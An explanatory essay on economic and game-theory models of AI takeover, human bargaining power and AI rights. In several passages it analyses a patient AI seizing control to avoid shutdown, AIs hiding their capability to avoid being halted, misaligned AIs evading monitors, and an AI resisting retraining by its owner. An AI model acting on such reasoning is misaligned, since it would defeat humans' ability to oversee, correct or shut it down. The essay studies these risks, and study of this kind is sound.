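| 40 | 0 | No value below 1 | None |

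When s is 38, only a very patient AI trades instead of taking. Once s reaches T, even the most patient AI takes, because trading would give up 60 in the first year and gain nothing later. The same formula applies to the game with rivals, where s is what the local AI can still take after people have left.

Thompson argues for a low s from comparative advantage, since the AI's processing power could be worth more in interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines than in making zinc. That explains why human work might be worth something, but the AI also has to get more by leaving people their mines and energy than by putting machines there. In Armstrong's example, it would get less. A person makes one video from 10,000 joules, so a tax can bring in at most one, while an AI that took the energy could make 500. This would put s far above T. The two writers disagree mainly about how much an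 AI could produce with people's resources, and self-improvement would tend to move the answer towards Armstrong's.

An AI that expected its machines to be ready in five years could tax people moderately until then and take everything afterwards. People could therefore infer very little from those moderate taxes about how the AI would treat them later.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can make backups of itself. But an AI that lasts indefinitely can still lose its territory to a rival or to its own successor. If the chance of that were one in three each year, a discount factor of 0.99 would effectively become 0.66 (0.99 × 2/3), just below the threshold in the first row of the table. Rapid self-improvement would make such a loss more likely.

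Even a patient AI might not treat people well. Thompson calls it a rational autocrat and accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the long-run value of what the owner could extract. Thompson also suggests that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, as some rulers have done, because people produce more if they expect to keep more. But in this game nobody can enforce that commitment, so the AI would keep it only as long as it gained from doing so.

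### Payment in advance

In the last game, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, so next year's output gives it no reason to hold back. An AI could be in this position if many AIs had shaky claims to the same zinc. Thompson borrows a solution from Peter Leeson's 2007 study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, so people produce only what they need to live on. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay first, and people then make the zinc and hand it over. They keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have.

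The AI could also ignore people and get its materials elsewhere. Let E be the value to the AI of buying the zinc and I the value of ignoring people. The zinc arrives only after a delay, so the AI multiplies E by a discount factor β, and it pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E.

If buying is worth 20 and ignoring people is worth 15 (also illustrative numbers), β has to be at least 0.75. If better mining robots raise the value of ignoring people to 19, β has to be at least 0.95. If that value reaches 20, the AI never pays, and people stay at subsistence.

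Thompson calls the credit game, in which people are paid in advance, the bleakest scenario, but by his own ranking they do better there than people who pay the monopolist's tax. This is partly because he changes his assumptions. In the games with taxing and skimming, the AI gains more by seizing people's reduced output than by buying zinc, while in the credit game it gains more by buying. Thompson justifies this by arguing that people at subsistence have so little zinc that stealing it would waste energy and compute. That is plausible for zinc they have already mined, but the argument doesn't cover the ore in the ground or the land they farm.

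The AI in this game also can't force anyone to work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* supposes that a superintelligence probably could, if people were productive enough to make it worthwhile. People who threaten to stop producing have much less leverage over an AI that can punish them for stopping.

### Is a short-sighted AI more dangerous?

Thompson uses the taxation game to argue that designing AI to have only short-term interests may backfire, because a powerful AI that cares little about next year has little reason not to take everything today. He is responding to safety researchers, including Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, who have suggested that such an AI would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down.

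The opposing case is easiest to see in a model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI earns a reward r in every period, and in each period there is a probability p that humans shut it down for good. It can end that risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but has a one-off cost C. With a discount factor γ,

value of cooperating = r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

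value of seizing control = γr/(1 − γ) − C.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward, and seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever reward the AI loses in the takeover. The AI seizes control unless that loss exceeds about 49 periods' reward. With γ at 0.9 and the same chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 9.2 and seizing control at most 9.0, so the AI leaves people in charge even if it would lose nothing in a takeover.

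Patience favors trade in Thompson's model because plunder reduces the AI's later income, but it favors takeover in Saklakov's because a takeover secures that income, none of which depends on human output. The mining firm is in a similar position to Saklakov's AI. Suppose evicting the town costs a one-off $100 million and brings in the extra $12 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth $240 million and the firm evicts, but at 15% it is worth only $80 million, less than the eviction costs, so the residents stay.

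Both results could hold for the same AI at different times. While people can still shut it down, a patient AI has more reason to seize power than a short-sighted one. Once it has power, it also has more reason to keep people productive, provided s is still below T. Short-sightedness therefore looks useful as a safeguard in AI that humans still control, and Thompson's warning applies to AI that has escaped control. Designers today are working on AI that humans still control, so the warning is a weak reason for them to make AI more patient and a better reason not to rely on short-sightedness alone.

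### When the AI can do without human output

Thompson concludes that people face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. That combination is less unlikely than it sounds, because the ability to leave and the AI's patience both protect people through the same threat, that the AI would lose human output. Refusing to produce without payment relies on this threat too. If machines can replace human output cheaply, all the protections that rely on it fail together. Punishment can work even if human labour is worthless, but it requires people to control something the AI needs, such as its electricity. In an economy that no longer needed human workers, AI might well run the power stations too.

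Thompson makes an exception for a self-sufficient AI that doesn't rely on human inputs. He expects it to have little reason to steal, but it might still do great harm as a side effect of pursuing its goals, for example through pollution. Following Ronald Coase's work on bargaining over such harms, he suggests that people could pay it to stop if the deal were cheap enough to define and enforce. He adds that people would have more reason to find a way to pay if the harm were greater.

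A greater incentive to pay an AI doesn't ensure that people have anything to offer it. Even if a self-sufficient AI has no use for human work, it may still want land and energy. Yudkowsky considers an AI that could capture all of the Sun's light and would have to give up about 0.45 billionths of it to leave Earth its share. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Offering Arnault a cookie for the $77 wouldn't work if he could buy the same cookie for less elsewhere. People would have to offer the AI something that would take it more resources to get without them, and Thompson doesn't say what that would be.

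## What happens to human bargaining power once AI can do without people?

Several writers hope that humans and AI will form a mutualism, the biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems develop and specialize together. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that if AI complements people instead of replacing them, they stay indispensable and so keep their bargaining power.

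In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni works out how long that bargaining power would last. Thompson's games are mostly about whether an AI would trade or steal. Mohseni instead supposes the two sides reach a peaceful deal and compares it with life before AI. He finds that people can end up worse off than before even under a deal they willingly accept. Once AI doesn't need them and they can't hurt it, no deal will make up for their losses unless the AI cares about them.

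### What a bargain guarantees

Either party to a bargain can refuse, so neither has to accept less than it would have if the talks failed. Economists call what a party would have in that case its disagreement point. Bargaining doesn't guarantee a party anything better than its disagreement point, which may be much worse than what it had before it met the other side.

Suppose a town earned $60 million a year before an AI firm moved in nearby. The firm has bought up most of the region's water, so without a deal the town would now earn $20 million and the firm $40 million. Together they would earn $120 million, $60 million more than they would apart. If they split that gain equally, the town gets $50 million. It should accept, because refusing would leave it with $20 million, but it is still $10 million poorer than before the firm came. If the firm couldn't take the water, the town would still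 earn $60 million without a deal. The gain from a deal would then be only $20 million, and the town's half would raise its income to $70 million.

The equal split follows John Nash's 1950 rule, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Mohseni uses a version with unequal bargaining power, in which the AI's power is p and people's is 1 − p. In the example, p is the firm's share of the gain, so with p at 0.9 the town would get $26 million. An AI might have a high p because it is more patient, acts faster or can make firmer commitments.

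Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that two parties who take turns making offers end up close to the split given by Nash's rule when delay does them almost no harm or when the risk that talks collapse is tiny. But the result depends on choosing the right fallback. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that being able to go elsewhere affects a deal only if a party would really do so, and their experiment supported this prediction.

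Suppose neither side earns anything while the talks last, and the firm could leave and earn $40 million alone. An equal split of $120 million gives it $60 million, so threatening to leave would not get it more. If it could earn $100 million alone, it would leave rather than accept less, and the town could get at most $20 million. On this view, an AI's growing ability to manage without people might leave their share unchanged for some time and then start to reduce it a lot.

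### How dependence limits what AI will pay

Mohseni's central result is about that upper limit, so it holds however the two sides divide their gains. In his model, people and the AI share one unit of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The share of resources that people get |
| x_h | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, more with its help) |
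| κ | Capability: how much the AI produces toward its own goal per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without human cooperation |
| α | Alignment: the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on human welfare |

In the calculations, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises with every extra bit of resources but by less each time. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. To reach the same level with AI, they need

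1 − e^(−s × x_h) = 1 − e^(−1).

This means s × x_h = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x_h is 0.2, and people with a fifth of the resources are as well off as they once were with all of them.

Now take an AI that doesn't care about people at all (α = 0). If it gives them a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces κθ. It therefore gains from paying them only if x is below 1 − θ, while they need more than x_h. Both sides can be better off than they would be without each other only if

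θ < 1 − x_h.

With s = 5, exchange can keep people whole only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. (People also need some minimum share to keep their work and institutions going. If this is larger than x_h, it takes the place of x_h in the condition.)

| Independence θ | Most the AI would pay | Human welfare at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
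| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The condition doesn't depend on capability, because greater capability raises an AI's output by the same proportion with or without human help. An AI could become a thousand times as capable and still pay people well, as long as it depended on them as much as before. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans, which benchmarks of AI progress don't measure.

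Rising human productivity helps too. If s were 50, people would need only 2% of the resources, and exchange could work until the AI was 98% independent. But once θ reaches 1 and the AI is fully independent, no value of s is high enough. Comparative advantage is also limited because it can keep θ slightly below 1, but what people add must still be worth more than the share of resources they need.

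An AI that bargains well won't give people as much as it would be willing to. As its bargaining power approaches 1, people get only what they would have without a deal, or what it takes to keep them working if that is more. If failed talks would cut people's welfare to half its level before AI, they could end up at that level, about 0.32, even if the AI depended on them completely. Mohseni traces a hypothetical path, with s set to 3, on which the AI's capability, independence, bargaining power and ability to harm people all rise together. People fall below their old welfare when the AI is about 34% independent, even though a deal that would benefit both sides exists until it is 67% independent.

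People may also have leverage because they can do damage. If they could destroy a fraction γ of the AI's potential output, the most it would pay would rise from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is fully independent and s is 5, they would need to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. A loss of 30 units would be enough at a capability of 100, where it is 30% of output, but too little at 1,000, where it is 3%. The AI would also be better off without people in this case, so the relationship isn't a mutualism, and the AI has a reason to remove the threat.

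### More buyers and more sellers

Competition among AIs raises the price of human help up to the same limit. Suppose several AIs want to work with people and only one can. The winner produces κ(1 − x) and each loser produces κθ, so the AIs keep raising x, the share of resources they offer people, until it equals 1 − θ. At 90% independence, the bidding stops at a tenth of the resources, whether there are two bidders or two hundred, because extra bidders don't make any AI need human help more. The AIs may not compete at all if they are copies of one model or belong to one developer.

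Competition among people weakens their bargaining power. Suppose a data centre can't run without technicians, and either of two towns could supply them. Each town would have $20 million without the contract. If one asks for $50 million, the other can ask for $49 million, and they undercut each other until the price is $20 million. Neither town has any leverage while the data centre can turn to the other, so they would have it only if they negotiated together.

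Some proposals for governing AI rely on control of chips and data centres. Mohseni points out that this leverage belongs to whoever holds the controls, which may be a small group. In one computed example, 5% of the population controls an input that the AI needs. Even with no alignment, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to avoid being worse off when the AI is only half independent. At an alignment of 0.75, average welfare would be higher than before AI, but 95% of people would be worse off. The gap depends on two of Mohseni's assumptions, that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If both groups were equal in these respects, the majority would also need no alignment when the AI is half independent.

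### How much would the AI have to care?

Once θ reaches 1, any resources that people get beyond what they could hold on to without a deal have to come from the AI's concern for them. For each small extra amount of resources it gives them, the AI loses κ of its own output, which counts with weight 1 − α. It gains the increase in human welfare, which counts with weight α. At the share x_h, that increase is s/e per unit of resources, where e is about 2.72. An AI with full bargaining power gives people more than x_h only if

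α × s/e > (1 − α) × κ, or α > κ/(κ + s/e).

When s is 5, alignment must exceed 0.84 if κ is 10 and 0.98 if κ is 100. If s grows as fast as capability, reaching 50 when κ is 100, the requirement stays at 0.84. The requirement would be somewhat lower if the AI had less bargaining power. But when s is 5, alignment must be at least 0.76 if κ is 10 and 0.97 if κ is 100, however the two sides divide the gains.

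These values depend on the units used to measure welfare and output, so 0.84 doesn't mean "84% aligned" in any everyday sense. As an exchange rate, they mean that at a capability of 10 the AI has to value one unit of human welfare as much as 5.4 units of its own output, and at a capability of 100, as much as 54 units. The trend is more informative than the numbers, because the requirement approaches 1 in any units if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's.

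An AI might also care about a measurable stand-in for welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If only half of any change in welfare shows up in that measure, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 behaves like one with 0.82. In the first example, the AI would then no longer care enough.

### Why a rising power can't promise today's terms

People who foresee this might try to negotiate a long-term agreement while AI still needs them. But an AI that later becomes stronger will have less reason to keep it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses this kind of shift in power to explain how two sides can end up fighting even when both know everything relevant and would prefer a peaceful split.

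Suppose people and an AI are dividing $100 billion a year. If they fought now, people would have a 70% chance of winning everything, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Fighting is therefore worth $56 billion a year to people and $24 billion to the AI, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave people $60 billion and the AI $40 billion. But by next year, the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90%. Fighting will then be worth $72 billion a year to the AI, so it won't accept less, and people will get at most $28 billion. Even if the AI offered people the whole $100 billion this year, they would do better by fighting now, provided they care enough about later years.

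In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the amount that peace saves. Here the AI's expected payoff from fighting rises by $48 billion a year, while peace saves only $20 billion. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50% and stayed there, the shift would be $16 billion. People could then keep up to $60 billion a year and would have no reason to fight.

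The size and speed of the shift are a particular concern with self-improving AI. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that recursive self-improvement and sudden jumps in ability could both change the balance of power quickly. Some possible compromises would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein, a philosopher, limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power because he thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

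Instead of fighting, people may be able to take the milder step of halting development and keeping the current deal. Mohseni shows that they will halt whenever they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even if the more capable AI could produce enough to make both sides better off. In one example, capability rises fiftyfold between two periods. If the AI has no alignment, these wasteful halts occur in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power that he tested. They occur in 86% at an alignment of 0.8 and disappear from 0.998 upwards. Moderate alignment makes halting more common because it gives people a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing.

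A binding promise would avoid the waste, but it must constrain an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. The terms will also reflect the balance of power at the time of agreement, so Mohseni recommends building such commitments while people can still stop the transition. States face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that making the promise credible would be hard if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain and use such an advantage, but that the available mechanisms could work well if they were unsure.

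People also have to know when to halt an AI, and a rule of halting any highly capable AI gives such systems a reason to look weak. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to an AI and testers would catch it hiding its ability 60% of the time. Hiding then brings the AI 40 on average, so it is worthwhile if the AI loses less than 40 by doing it. In Mohseni's model, aligned AIs have the same incentive, so concealment is not evidence of misalignment. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are rare enough that people let weak-looking ones continue. Researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, so the behaviour is possible, but this doesn't show that models would choose it to avoid being halted.

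### When do less aligned AIs spread?

Even if the first powerful AIs care about people, others may replace them. Suppose an aligned AI leaves people a fifth of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned kind grows faster unless someone penalizes it. Let q be the chance that monitors detect a misaligned AI, σ the fraction of its resources that they then remove, and x_a the share that aligned AIs leave to people. Mohseni shows that misaligned AIs spread if

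σq < x_a.

If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch, the expected penalty is 0.25. That exceeds the 0.2 share of resources that aligned AIs leave people, so the misaligned AIs die out. If they get better at hiding and monitors catch only 30%, the penalty drops to 0.15 and they take over. More generous aligned AIs need more protection. If they left people 40% of their resources, the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.4.

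Keeping misaligned AIs from spreading gets harder if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, because detection then gets worse as misaligned AIs spread. With the original penalty of 0.25, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 20% of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside that population.

A few very caring AIs can't make up for the others indefinitely. When one AI gives resources to people, every other AI that cares about people benefits without giving anything, so each would rather another AI gave. The AIs that do give grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources of its own falls below the required alignment (0.98 in the example with κ at 100 and s at 5), the human share eventually drops to x_h or lower.

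This assumes that AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Today, developers decide which models to copy and which to retire, and Mohseni accepts that this is more like domestication than natural selection. He counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a misaligned model or a customer stops using it. The assumption would be more realistic in an economy where AIs controlled their own resources and paid for their own copies.

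### What the proofs leave open

Mohseni proves what follows from his model, and the main results take only a few lines of algebra. He used Claude for some of the mathematical analysis and drafting, and says he reviewed the proofs independently. He assumes, but doesn't prove, that as AI gets more capable it will need people less, bargain harder, be able to harm them more and have less to fear from them, which is the path that leads to the bad outcome. If people kept finding new tasks that AI needed them to do, AI might always depend on them.

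He also tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. In 62% of them, there was a deal that would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, but an AI with no concern for people agreed to one in only 37%. The difference was due to the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

The claim that alignment has to be nearly perfect also depends on assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if the value the AI gets from extra resources grows without limit, relative to their value to people, as the AI becomes more capable. When he ran the same combinations with goals that weren't insatiable, the share that required an alignment of 0.9 or more fell from 42% to zero. Whether a self-improving AI would have insatiable goals, which the model doesn't establish, therefore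 matters at least as much as how capable it becomes.

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic. His *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes legal freedoms that would let AIs pursue their goals openly, to the benefit of both people and AIs. Mohseni draws on Barnett for the objection that people who care only about consumption need few resources to be satisfied, so an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but thinks people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which would interfere with even limited goals. Suppose this control has half the weight in people's welfare, and there is a 50% chance that they would use it to correct the AI. If the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely, it needs an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept this control. If the chance of correction is 90%, it needs at least 0.64, so an AI must care more about people to accept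 more effective oversight.

Growth might also reduce the share of resources needed to support people, as in the example where s rises along with capability and the required alignment stays at 0.84. Mohseni replies that this doesn't help with an AI that has no concern for people, because the AI still loses something on every unit it leaves them. He also doubts that technology can keep reducing the land, food and energy that people need, even though his own formula for welfare assumes they can live as well as before on any share, however small, if s is high enough. Adding a minimum food requirement to the formula would make its results less favourable to people.

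Some very unequal partners in nature stay together, such as cells and their mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. Mohseni thinks these partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the essential work. Domesticated animals have their reproduction controlled, and people who hope for a partnership with AI want to avoid being in that position.

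However, humans and AI could coexist peacefully without being partners. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance of conflict or indifference, and that there is no reason to expect humans and AI to differ. Rapid self-improvement seems to be such a reason, because few rivals in nature become many times more capable within a few years.

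Still, an AI that didn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then be no worse off than before AI, even though the mutualism had ended. His prediction that they will lose out holds only if the AI wants resources that people have or need. It could get these without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for energy, which was Smith's worry, or for land and materials.

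## Can human ownership and law keep the economy serving people?

An AI economy could drive up the price of land and energy without harming people who can afford to pay more. Once machines can do every job, people's wages may not cover the higher prices, but income from property they own could be enough.

Suppose AI runs every firm and people own all the shares. Each year the firms sell $60 trillion worth of machines and materials to one another, and $40 trillion worth of food, housing and travel to people. Nobody earns a wage, so the $40 trillion goes back to people as dividends, which they spend on the same things the next year. An AI running a bakery has a reason to bake for people even if it doesn't care about them, because otherwise they would spend their money at another bakery. People are no longer useful as workers, but unlike the horses that machines replaced, they are still customers.

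In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel work out what would happen to incomes in such an economy. Like Restrepo, they expect labour's share of income to approach zero once machines can do all the work. Owners of capital, who have historically received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries, would then receive nearly all of it.

### People who own little

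Trammell and Patel give figures for the publicly traded shares that American households held in 2023. The last column below shows what each person would receive if 100 Americans split $10,000 in dividends in proportion to these holdings, assuming everyone within a group held the same amount.

| Wealth group | Share of stock | Dividends per person |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433 |
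| Next 40% | 6% | $15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $2 |

A firm looking for customers would find that one person had $5,400 and the poorest fifty had $100 between them. Houses wouldn't close much of the gap. They make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel don't expect an ordinary house to gain much value from automation, because it plays no part in producing computers, robots or energy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

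Fast growth could still make small holdings or gifts sufficient. If all dividends grew a thousandfold, the $2 would become $2,000. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* supposes that American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. If their wealth doubled 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth. This would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months. But recipients would depend on the generosity of the rich.

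It is less clear whether the gap would widen. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that present shares of wealth would freeze, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because richer people save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year, but one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%. After 50 years, the first is about 33 times as rich as the second. The second family is still doing well, but a family that spends its capital is in trouble because it has no wages to start again with.

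### Would people remain the owners?

Humans as a group might also lose their dominance to AI. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares humans with the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries peacefully. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and industrialists kept part of the gain because they knew better than landlords what a site was worth to their business.

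Beren expects AI agents to keep part of the value they create in the same way. If 1% of wealth leaks to them in each round of growth, humans own 0.99ⁿ of the economy after *n* rounds, and their share falls below half after 69 rounds. With a 10% leak, it takes only seven. But if the economy doubled in each of those seven rounds, humans would own 48% of an economy 128 times as large and would be 61 times as rich as when they started. Beren accepts that nearly everyone might live in great abundance while this happened, but people would lose control of the economy.

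A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objects that aristocrats never shared a single interest. A landowner could do well by selling fields and buying railway shares even as landowners in general lost power. The commenter also argues that anyone who sees AIs as deserving heirs, as people see their children, should find a peaceful loss of human power much less troubling. Whether to see AIs that way is a moral question that economics can't settle.

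But an AI that can't legally own anything can't openly build up a fortune, so on paper people would keep all the wealth unless AI systems hid assets or lawmakers gave them property rights.

### Would AIs respect human property?

Shares are worth something only while somebody enforces the owner's claim. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks Trammell and Patel's scenario contradicts itself on this point. He doubts that AI could become dominant while property law stayed stable, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi complains more generally that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated.

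*Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a reason to expect the law to hold. Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with few skills to offer doesn't need the locals to share her values, but she does need them to respect her savings. Hanson thinks robots would respect people's savings if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. He therefore considers a law that all parties accept more important than getting the robots' values right.

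Suppose, using invented figures, that AIs own $900 trillion of property and people own $10 trillion. If the AIs seized the $10 trillion, they could set a precedent for taking property from one another. They would gain from the seizure only if it added less than 10/900, or about 1.1 percentage points, to the chance that their own property rights collapse. If people owned only $1 trillion, the limit would be about 0.1 points. By this argument, people become safer as their share shrinks, because the AIs have less to gain by robbing them.

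The argument fails if AIs can take human property without weakening their own property rights. Human legal systems have protected members' property while denying outsiders the same protection. For generations, American courts enforced contracts between slave owners while denying enslaved people any right to property. AIs might distinguish just as clearly between themselves and humans, though this would be harder if both owned shares in the same firms and relied on the same contracts.

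### Letting AIs own property and make contracts

Barnett proposes to bring AI agents into the legal system by giving them many of the rights that adult humans have, including ownership of themselves and the ability to make contracts, instead of relying on safety measures that restrain them. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes the hoped-for result as an equilibrium in which humans and AIs share power, and uses Beren's example of the aristocracy to illustrate how peaceful the transition might be.

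Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the legal case in more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and people who foresee the resistance have reason to strike first.

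Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking no matter what the other side does, even though both would prefer peace. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| Outcome | Without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 each | 13 each |
| Only one attacks | 5 to the attacker, 0 to the other | 5 to the attacker, 0 to the other |
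| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without contracts, an AI that expects peace gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If it expects an attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. So it attacks either way. People reason the same way, and each side gets 1.

Contracts make peace more valuable. For example, people might supply computing power in return for the cure to a deadly cancer. Courts can enforce billions of small deals, but they can't enforce a treaty not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. In the table, these deals are worth 10 to each side, so an AI that expects peace now gets 13 by keeping it and only 5 by attacking.

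An AI that expects an attack should still strike first, so some trust is necessary. With these payoffs, the AI stays peaceful as long as it puts the chance of a human attack below 8/9, or about 89%. The rights protect people only as long as people have something to sell. If the AI's gain from trade fell from 10 to 2.5, it would stay peaceful only if it put that chance below 1 in 3, and at a gain of 2 or less it would be back in the original dilemma.

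Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler reforms. Legal duties alone would hardly deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off, whereas an AI with property has something to lose. If AIs had a right not to be shut down, any benefit to them would come at people's expense, so people can't credibly promise to honour that right as AIs become more capable.

Like Goldstein's analysis of war between humans and AI, the proposal is meant for AI of roughly human-level power. Salib and Goldstein admit that much stronger systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by destroying them. They add that comparative advantage could give even some superintelligent AIs a reason to trade. But such an AI might still gain more by taking than by trading, as in Armstrong's example. A self-improving AI might also pass quickly through the range of power in which the rights help, and keep the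 wealth it acquired there. Companies have little commercial reason to support the proposal, because they would have to give up some of the value of the AIs they own.

### Paying AIs that dislike risk

People might have to offer an AI much less if it disliked gambling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, and then paying them for their work. In its main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a utility of

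u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The AI's first $100 raises its utility from 0 to 0.63, $394 raises it to 0.98, and no amount of money can raise it above 1. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would end up with nothing if it failed. Rebellion is worth 0.5 to it. If people offer $394 for its cooperation and it sees a 51% chance that they will pay, the offer is worth 0.51 × 0.98, or just over 0.5, so it cooperates. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need an offer of about 98% of the universe (0.50/0.51) to cooperate at the same odds.

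At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. The AI doesn't have to be this risk-averse. If it were 10,000 times less so, the payment would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a company could afford if the AI did superhuman work. Too much risk aversion would backfire, because the AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a decent chance of much higher pay.

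No payment will deter an AI that thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. For example, an AI that is 99% sure of winning and 98% sure of being paid will rebel whatever the wages are. Forethought acknowledges this and suggests making deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their own misalignment or do safety research in return. Forethought also thinks that an AI with these preferences would want to keep them, which matters if the AI helps design its successors. The proposal depends on training that reliably produces these preferences, and Forethought is only cautiously optimistic about that.

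### Why firms and governments have served people

People might lose their influence even if no AI ever breaks a law or a contract. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that firms, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because people voted and shopped, but largely because these institutions needed people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who mistreats the public too badly risks a revolt, which the police may refuse to put down.

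AI could replace people in all these roles within a short period, and losing influence in one place makes it harder to keep elsewhere. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have less and less control over what happens, and a worse one, in which AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

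Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the political side of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of some oil states. A government funded by income tax has a financial reason to educate its citizens. Suppose schooling costs $1,000 per child and later brings in $1,500 in extra tax. If AI cuts the value of human work by 90%, the extra tax falls to $150 and the government loses $850 per child. Governments funded by oil already face a similar calculation, and Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will also stop investing in people.

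Some oil states do look after their people. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Oman had few schools or hospitals in 1970, when a new sultan took power during a rebellion and began spending oil money on them. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. Oman's is less encouraging, because a government with automated police and weapons would have less to fear from a rebellion. Citizens of some Gulf monarchies live well on oil money but can't vote their rulers out, which resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

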